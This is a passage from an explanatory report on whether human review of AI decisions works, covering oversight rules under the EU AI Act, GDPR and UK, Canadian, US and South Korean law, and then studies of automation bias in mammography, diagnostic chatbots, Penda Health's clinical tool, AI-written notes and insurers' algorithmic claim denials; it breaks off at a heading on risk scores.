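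Article 26 does not mention time. A court might count time as part of "necessary support", but the Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum number of minutes per file. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing what a reviewer has to check with the information, time and authority the reviewer has. A serious shortage of any one of these can make the review inadequate, even if the others are sufficient. By that standard, a well-trained disability officer with two minutes for a 40-page medical file is not overseeing the software. The proposal is about clinical records, and no court has adopted it as a reading of Article 26, but an inspector could easily apply it.

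Some of the office's other duties are easier to enforce because they don't depend on an individual officer's alertness and they leave a record that outside bodies can check. The office must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. As a public authority, it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. It must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use.

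The claimant has a right to know that a high-risk system assisted in the decision, and a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, although *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals, attributes the duty to explain to Article 26. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation may give the claimant the evidence for an appeal, but it does not itself restore a lost benefit.

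Dennstädt and colleagues report that breaching the duties for high-risk AI systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Welfare offices may be less exposed to fines than companies, because the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The EU has relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 separately requires overseers to have the necessary training, which is more demanding but applies only to high-risk systems.

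### Which health and benefit systems count as high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. As reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, so the disability software is high-risk.

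A system can be high-risk even if an officer must approve its recommendations. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes as high-risk a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. Software that only flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, even though a person then investigates, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that human involvement does not remove high-risk status. If it did, an agency could escape the duty to provide proper oversight by having an officer click "approve".

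The line between high-risk and exempt tools is less obvious when a tool assists the case handler indirectly. The Commission treats a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a specific claim as high-risk. It exempts a chatbot that supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, if the case handler reviews the information. It also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on health care benefits, if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves.

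This last exemption depends on a genuine human review, but an exempt system carries none of the Article 14 duties that are supposed to make such a review possible. If the disability officer reads only the summary, a missing sentence about a relapse could decide the case. The exemption is least safe for agencies that bought the tool to save reading time, because they are the most likely to skip the underlying reports. The Act reduces this risk somewhat by denying the exemption to any listed system that profiles people.

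In health care, Annex III covers software that sorts emergency calls by urgency or prioritises patients in an emergency department. It also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. According to the European Commission, it does not cover handling health insurance claims, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing risk or setting a price. A private insurer in the EU that used a system like Cigna's PXDX to deny claims would therefore fall outside the insurance entry, although the GDPR would still apply. The distinction between claims and pricing is hard to defend on grounds of harm, because losing cover for an operation can matter far more to a patient than a higher premium. Some American states regulate insurers' medical reviews directly.

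Much diagnostic software is classed as high-risk through the product route, which applies if the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Atiku and colleagues explain that a program that drafts clinical notes is high-risk if it qualifies as a device of this kind, but not merely because it writes clinical text. Two programs that make the same mistake in a discharge letter could therefore be subject to different oversight duties, depending on what their makers intended them to do.

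These classifications could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission consulted on the drafts until July 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

### When the EU duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed most of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, which include public benefits and emergency triage. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

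Systems already in use may have longer to comply. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk AI used by public authorities. Under a transitional rule, systems in service before the main duties begin fall under the Act earlier only if their design changes significantly. A welfare office that installs disability software in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could use it for nearly three years without having to meet Article 14. Until then, its claimants would depend mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

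One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirement, so standards will largely determine what "effectively overseen" means in practice. The briefing *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

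A draft standard on human oversight was open for public enquiry until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the listing by the German standards institute, DIN. According to StandICT.eu's page of the same name, the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance, applies to all sectors and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may help the supplier of the disability software more than it helps the officer's manager. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14, and the European Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers.

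Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready to meet their obligations under the Act. But a postponement helps patients only if hospitals use it to train staff and change how they work. The Act does not require hospitals to show progress in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom: was the involvement meaningful?

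Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify what qualifies by regulation.

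This makes the legal question depend on what the officer did. The involvement was probably meaningful if the officer read the reports and could have refused the recommendation, even if the officer agreed with the software, but probably not if the officer only approved a list of names. The regulator, the ICO, took much the same approach in its guidance on the older wording. It expected reviewers to have real influence on the outcome, to weigh the output against other information, and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

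The British test is clearer than the EU's, but its result matters less because, for most decisions, the 2025 Act replaced the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so they cover the disability claimant. Without the claimant's explicit consent, a solely automated decision needs a basis in law or a contract and must serve a substantial public interest.

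A legal basis may be easy to find. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. In the terms used earlier, that is determination without a guarantee of oversight in the individual case. A housing claimant whose file contained only payroll data would have less protection than the disability claimant, although both could lose their income through the same kind of error.

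### Canada: how serious is the decision?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It took effect in 2019, and the government revised it in June 2025. The directive covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official approve the output.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns an impact level from I to IV. Level II covers moderate effects that are probably reversible and short-term, and level III covers serious, ongoing effects that are difficult to reverse. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision.

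For someone on the federal Canada Pension Plan disability benefit, the directive's protection depends largely on the level assigned to the decision. A department might argue that stopping the benefit is level II, because it can pay arrears if the claimant wins an appeal. But the claimant may lose a home in the meantime, which supports level III. Departments complete the assessment themselves and must publish the results, so outsiders can at least dispute the classification. Classifying decisions in advance is more predictable than asking afterwards whether an officer's involvement was meaningful. But even at level III, the directive cannot ensure that the person who makes the final decision has read the file.

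At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision and give them a meaningful explanation of it, with more detail at higher levels. The directive is an internal government instruction and does not apply to provincial welfare offices, which run many of the country's disability programmes.

### The United States: was the output a principal basis?

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition resembles the SCHUFA test, and it still applies when an officer approves the decision. AI used to adjudicate critical federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact, but an agency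 can determine that a particular use is not.

If the disability software is high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and the memorandum requires them to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if, for instance, it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

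The memorandum does not require a human to decide before the payments end. A claimant's enforceable rights come from the Constitution and social security law, not from the memorandum. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a full hearing before the government stops payments, because claimants already had notice, a chance to respond and a later hearing. Those protections apply whether or not an agency uses software, but they do not require anyone to show that the officer could understand the software's recommendation.

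### South Korea: has someone arranged oversight?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its high-impact category includes AI used in health care, medical devices and decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as eligibility checks for public services. Businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also have plans for managing risk, protecting users and explaining results, and keep documents showing what they have done.

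Like Article 14, the Act requires oversight of the system, not human approval of each decision, but it specifies much less about what the overseer must be able to do. Its duties fall on AI business operators, which clearly include the supplier of the disability software but may not include a welfare office that only uses it. The claimant should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind the result, where technically and reasonably possible. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so enforcement has hardly begun.

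### The tests side by side

The table applies each test to the disability case.

| Regime | Who must be involved | At what point | With what powers | What the claimant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An officer who really decides, unless an exception applies | Before the benefit stops, or afterwards on request if the law allows automation | To change the decision | Human intervention, a hearing for their views, a challenge |
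| EU AI Act (benefits from December 2027) | Trained overseers with authority and support | While the system is in use | To understand, interpret, override and halt it | Notice that AI assisted, and an explanation |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A person with meaningful involvement, unless a law or consent allows automation | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | To weigh the output and reject it | Information, human intervention, a challenge |
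| Canada, levels III and IV | An official who makes the final decision | At defined points and at the end | To decide the case | An explanation and a route of appeal |
| US, M-25-21 | Trained staff and accountable managers | During use, and in reviews or appeals | To intervene as the use requires | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| South Korea | People whom the AI business assigns to supervise | While the system is in use | To manage and supervise it | An explanation, where feasible |

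## Does human review of AI work in health care?

The laws described above rely on a trained person to notice when the software is wrong. Medical researchers have tested whether this happens, often by deliberately showing doctors wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The results are mostly discouraging, but they have been better in large trials with real patients, where the software made errors only at its usual rate.

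### Reading scans when the software is wrong

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

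| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right. The experiment compared images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI, so the radiologists might have made some of these mistakes on their own.

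*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided reading. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

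On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Among healthy women whom the tool wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so with AI, although the tool had put three marks on the image. The marks had low scores, between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

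Readers can check a false alarm by looking at the spot the software marked, but a missed cancer leaves them no mark to check. Experience seems to help more with false alarms than with missed cancers. In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the software falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear in both cases. Long experience did not protect the British readers, however, when their software marked nothing.

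These experiments are weak evidence of how often patients come to harm, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. They chose cases so that the British tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in its test. The readers also always used AI in the second round, so the order may have affected the results. AI support could raise accuracy when researchers did not select cases for the software's mistakes, as in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study of 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer.

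### Faulty advice from language models

A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis can also give the doctor reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave one group the unaltered recommendations and planted errors in three of the six for the other group.

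Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was faulty in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points.

These doctors knew about automation bias and were free to ignore the chatbot, but many still made errors by following it. This casts doubt on the approach of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. However, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

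Doctors and software can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who did not see the suggestion gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Counting every match with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would therefore greatly overstate the software's influence.

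Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so nearly all of its advantage over the doctors was lost under human review.

The form of the advice may affect both kinds of failure. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither a bare answer nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought a clear gain.

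When GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% with the other two formats. The ranking seems to have left clinicians less discretion in this experiment, although WHO's experts had suggested that hospitals might prefer tools that rank several options because they would leave clinicians more. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain, because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The reasoning gave no significant benefit on cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

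Studies that use written cases may exaggerate how readily doctors copy a machine, since no patient is there to contradict it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show what the specialists would have done with a bad assessment.

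### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. AI raises this share substantially. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because doctors found more small growths.

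A 2025 study at four Polish centres measured how well doctors who were used to working with an AI tool performed without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that AI was making doctors worse at their jobs.

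The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but there are good reasons to doubt that it reflects lost skill. The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so other changes between the periods could have contributed. For example, the centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those done with AI, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes thousands of examinations to build.

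The doctors may simply have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a box on the screen. They could reverse that habit, but a missed adenoma is just as harmful to the patient whether habit or lost skill is the cause. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test the same doctors repeatedly, with and without AI, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further study, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

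### MASAI: deciding where a second radiologist should look

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

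*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of the standard 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% fall in reading work that the trial measured. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the other group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in the Lancet in January 2026, reported the trial's final results, including whether screening with AI missed more cancers. It compared rates of interval cancers, which come to light after a clear mammogram, before the next one is due or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity,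 the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The researchers set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and the trial narrowly showed this. It does not establish that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, as many news reports said. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a cut of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth.

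The better detection rate also calls for caution. The figures in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) show that screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screening. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them only led to unnecessary treatment. The trial's analyses did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

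MASAI tested a way of organising work and did not measure how well radiologists corrected the software. A cancer that the software scored low went to a single radiologist looking at an image with few marks or none, the same situation in which the British readers did so badly. Such cases must have been rare enough for the gains elsewhere to outweigh them. If a hospital installed a weaker system under the same rules, they might be common enough to outweigh the gains.

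A German study of ordinary practice found similar results, though it was not randomised. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. The software could also warn radiologists, but only after they had read a suspicious examination and marked it as normal, so the warning could not have influenced that reading.

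### Penda Health: good advice that clinicians ignored

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are not physicians but hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe. Since 2024 the clinicians have had AI Consult, a tool built on a language model. It reads the notes a clinician has entered and comments on the clinician's diagnosis and treatment. The clinician then reviews those comments.

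In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but the reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Some errors occurred because the model did not account for local conditions. For example, it classed a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

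Clinicians fully or partly followed 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). When their own notes contained a risk to the patient, they used the advice to reduce it in only 22% of cases. They therefore appear to have followed harmful advice more often than they used helpful advice. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

When the researchers re-examined the recommendations that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. The figures may therefore reflect the effort of changing a plan as much as misplaced trust. A single reviewer also raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

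Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal, so clinicians no longer had to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and the model's developer, OpenAI, covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records.

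Fewer errors in the records did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Failure included persistent symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned referral to hospital and a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated that the AI group had five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This difference was not statistically significant.

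The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which proved optimistic because most of these patients get better anyway. A small benefit remains possible. The clinicians with AI also wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Better notes are weaker evidence of better care than they seem, because the clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. Independent reviewers linked none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

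An expert panel examined 1,000 red signals and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573, and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. In terms of the earlier formula, the reviewers spoiled correct outputs far more often than they caught wrong ones.

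Clinicians had no incentive to take the advice, and some had lost faith in it. Users of the first version said they trusted it less when it suggested drugs or tests their clinics did not have. Such obvious errors can do further harm by leading people to ignore later warnings that matter.

### Why AI-written notes are hard to check

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reads and signs. This seems safe because the doctor was in the room. If the draft lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned, the doctor can see it and delete it.

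Omissions in an AI-written note are hard to spot because every sentence in the note can still be accurate. Suppose a patient mentions, while putting on a coat, that they stopped taking their blood thinner last week, and the software leaves this out as small talk. To find the gap, the doctor has to recall the whole conversation and compare it with the note, which is most of the work of writing one.

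Doctors rarely check a note against the recording because it takes too long. A doctor can read a 300-word note in about a minute and a half, but replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes. A doctor who signs 20 notes at the end of the day heard the first patient's remark about the blood thinner eight hours and 19 patients earlier. The next clinician to read the note wasn't at the consultation, so they have no way of knowing that anything is missing.

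Errors in AI-written notes are harder to catch when the writing is good, because reviewers are more likely to suspect a badly written note. Atiku and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written summaries read clearly but left out clinically relevant facts, and others in which rewriting a note with AI improved its language but lost medical detail. A draft may also record what doctors decided but not why, so doctors who have to correct it must reconstruct the reasoning themselves.

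Atiku and colleagues looked at how health workers describe this work in online discussions. Some reported that drafting was faster but that they still had to check sources and make corrections. Others feared that managers would use the saved time to add patients before anyone had measured how long the checking takes. The evidence is thin because the AI part of the study rests mainly on four Reddit threads, and nobody observed the contributors at work. The fear is still reasonable, because a clinic that books two more patients a day when notes get faster takes away time in which a doctor might have remembered a detail such as a patient's blood thinner.

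Penda's arrangement avoids part of this difficulty. The clinician writes the note from direct contact with the patient, and the software then looks for gaps. It can check every note equally thoroughly against a long list of what such notes usually contain. The software cannot detect that the remark at the door is missing either, but a clinician who writes the note at least has to think about what to include.

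### Insurers: who decides that care is unnecessary?

Doctors who review claims for an insurer never meet the patient, and they work for a company that saves money when it denies a claim. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 batch denials, which comes to about 100 hours in total. A doctor cannot catch an error at that speed, but the denials may still have been correct. Nobody has published a comparison of those denials with the patients' records.

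Cigna says the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. This is a fair point about the immediate danger, but a patient who receives the bill may hesitate to have the next test. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by Cigna members to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would have legal merit if the alleged facts were true.

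The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, its nursing home algorithm, allege an error rate of 90%. They base this on appeals, which they say patients won more than 90% of the time, but they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the denials that weren't appealed could be far lower.

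A random sample gives a better idea of how often insurers wrongly refuse care. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of requests for care that large private Medicare plans had refused, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The study did not look at AI specifically, so it doesn't measure how nH Predict performs, but an outside body could use the same method to find out.

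UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The company may have broken that promise if, as the plaintiffs allege but have not proven, software made the decisions in practice.

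The majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee with access to internal records reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, a period in which the company was automating more of its review process. UnitedHealth replied that the report misrepresented its practices. The rise does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because other policies changed in the same years.

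California has responded with SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025 that prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. AI software may still approve care by itself, but it may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

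This is close to the rule suggested earlier for welfare, under which a person decides before a refusal takes effect. The duty to consider the patient's history is the most valuable part, since a doctor who signs a batch of medical-necessity denials without opening the files would plainly break it. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to publish how long their reviews take, so a regulator has to investigate to find violations. The law also does not cover everyone, because federal law largely shields the plans that many big employers fund themselves and governs private Medicare plans.

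Federal rules for private Medicare plans are similar. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer could not end a nursing home stay merely because software had predicted it would be over by then.

CMS has since brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior approval. Its WISeR model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to last six years. Technology companies review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. Software may help sort the requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one.

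The companies in WISeR earn a share of the spending they prevent. Critics object that this rewards refusals, even when a person signs them. CMS answers that it audits the reviews and adjusts the payments for their quality, and that doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like. These protections are worth having, but a doctor's office needs enough staff to keep resubmitting. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, WISeR guarantees a reviewer with the power to approve a request, but the reviewer's employer has a financial interest in refusing it.

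### What distinguishes the settings where review helped

No experiment has compared these settings directly, and they differ in too many ways to tell how much each feature contributes. Still, a hospital or regulator could check for the differences in the table before relying on a reviewer.

| Setting | What the reviewer can compare the output with | What discourages disagreement | How mistakes come to light |
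|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI screening | The whole mammogram | An image without marks | Two years of cancer diagnoses |
| Penda's clinics | The patient in the room | Little, and staff often ignored the advice | Calls to patients after 3 and 14 days |
| AI-written notes | Memory of the consultation | A fluent draft and a full schedule | A later problem, if anyone traces it |
| Cigna's batch denials, as reported | Nothing, if the file stays closed | The pace of the work | The patient's appeal |

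Reviewers' access to the original evidence seems to matter most. MASAI's radiologists had the same image that the software analysed, so they could find a cancer it had not marked. A doctor who signs a note from memory has only part of the evidence, and one who signs a batch of denials may have none. But access is not sufficient, because the British readers also had the whole image and the lack of a mark still misled them.

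Review arrangements also differ in how they use people's limited attention. MASAI gave a second reader only to the tenth of examinations most likely to show cancer. A trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried something similar with chatbot advice. It gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

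That is a useful gain from a simple measure, but the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. Like any automatic warning, the traffic light can also miss errors. If the other models make the same mistake as the first, the light turns green and the doctor has even less reason to check.

Human review also depends on the reviewer's incentives. Penda's clinicians were free to disagree with the tool but did so too often, so patients missed out on some good advice. Staff at UnitedHealth's subsidiary allegedly risked their jobs if they departed from the projections. Penda needs its clinicians to take sound warnings more seriously, and would benefit from removing the advice that makes them distrust the tool. An insurer, by contrast, has to ensure that reviewers gain no more from refusing care than from approving it.

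MASAI's organisers counted the cancers that everyone had missed, so they could tell whether their arrangement worked. An insurer that counts only successful appeals learns almost nothing about the patients who gave up. It could have independent doctors re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen denials each year using the full records, as the inspector general did. A clinic could check AI-written notes by replaying a sample of consultations and listing what the signed versions left out.

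## Does human review work in welfare and other public services?

Welfare offices have no equivalent of the later cancer diagnoses that revealed what radiologists in the MASAI trial had missed. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may appeal, but may instead borrow money or move in with relatives, and then the officer who approved the decision never learns of the mistake. Most evidence on review in public services therefore comes from experiments, in which researchers can measure the outcome, and from scandals, in which courts and inquiries established the facts years later.

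Experiments and public inquiries are both imperfect sources of evidence. Participants in an experiment don't have to face a family they have wrongly refused, and public inquiries don't examine offices where review worked.

### How people use risk scores

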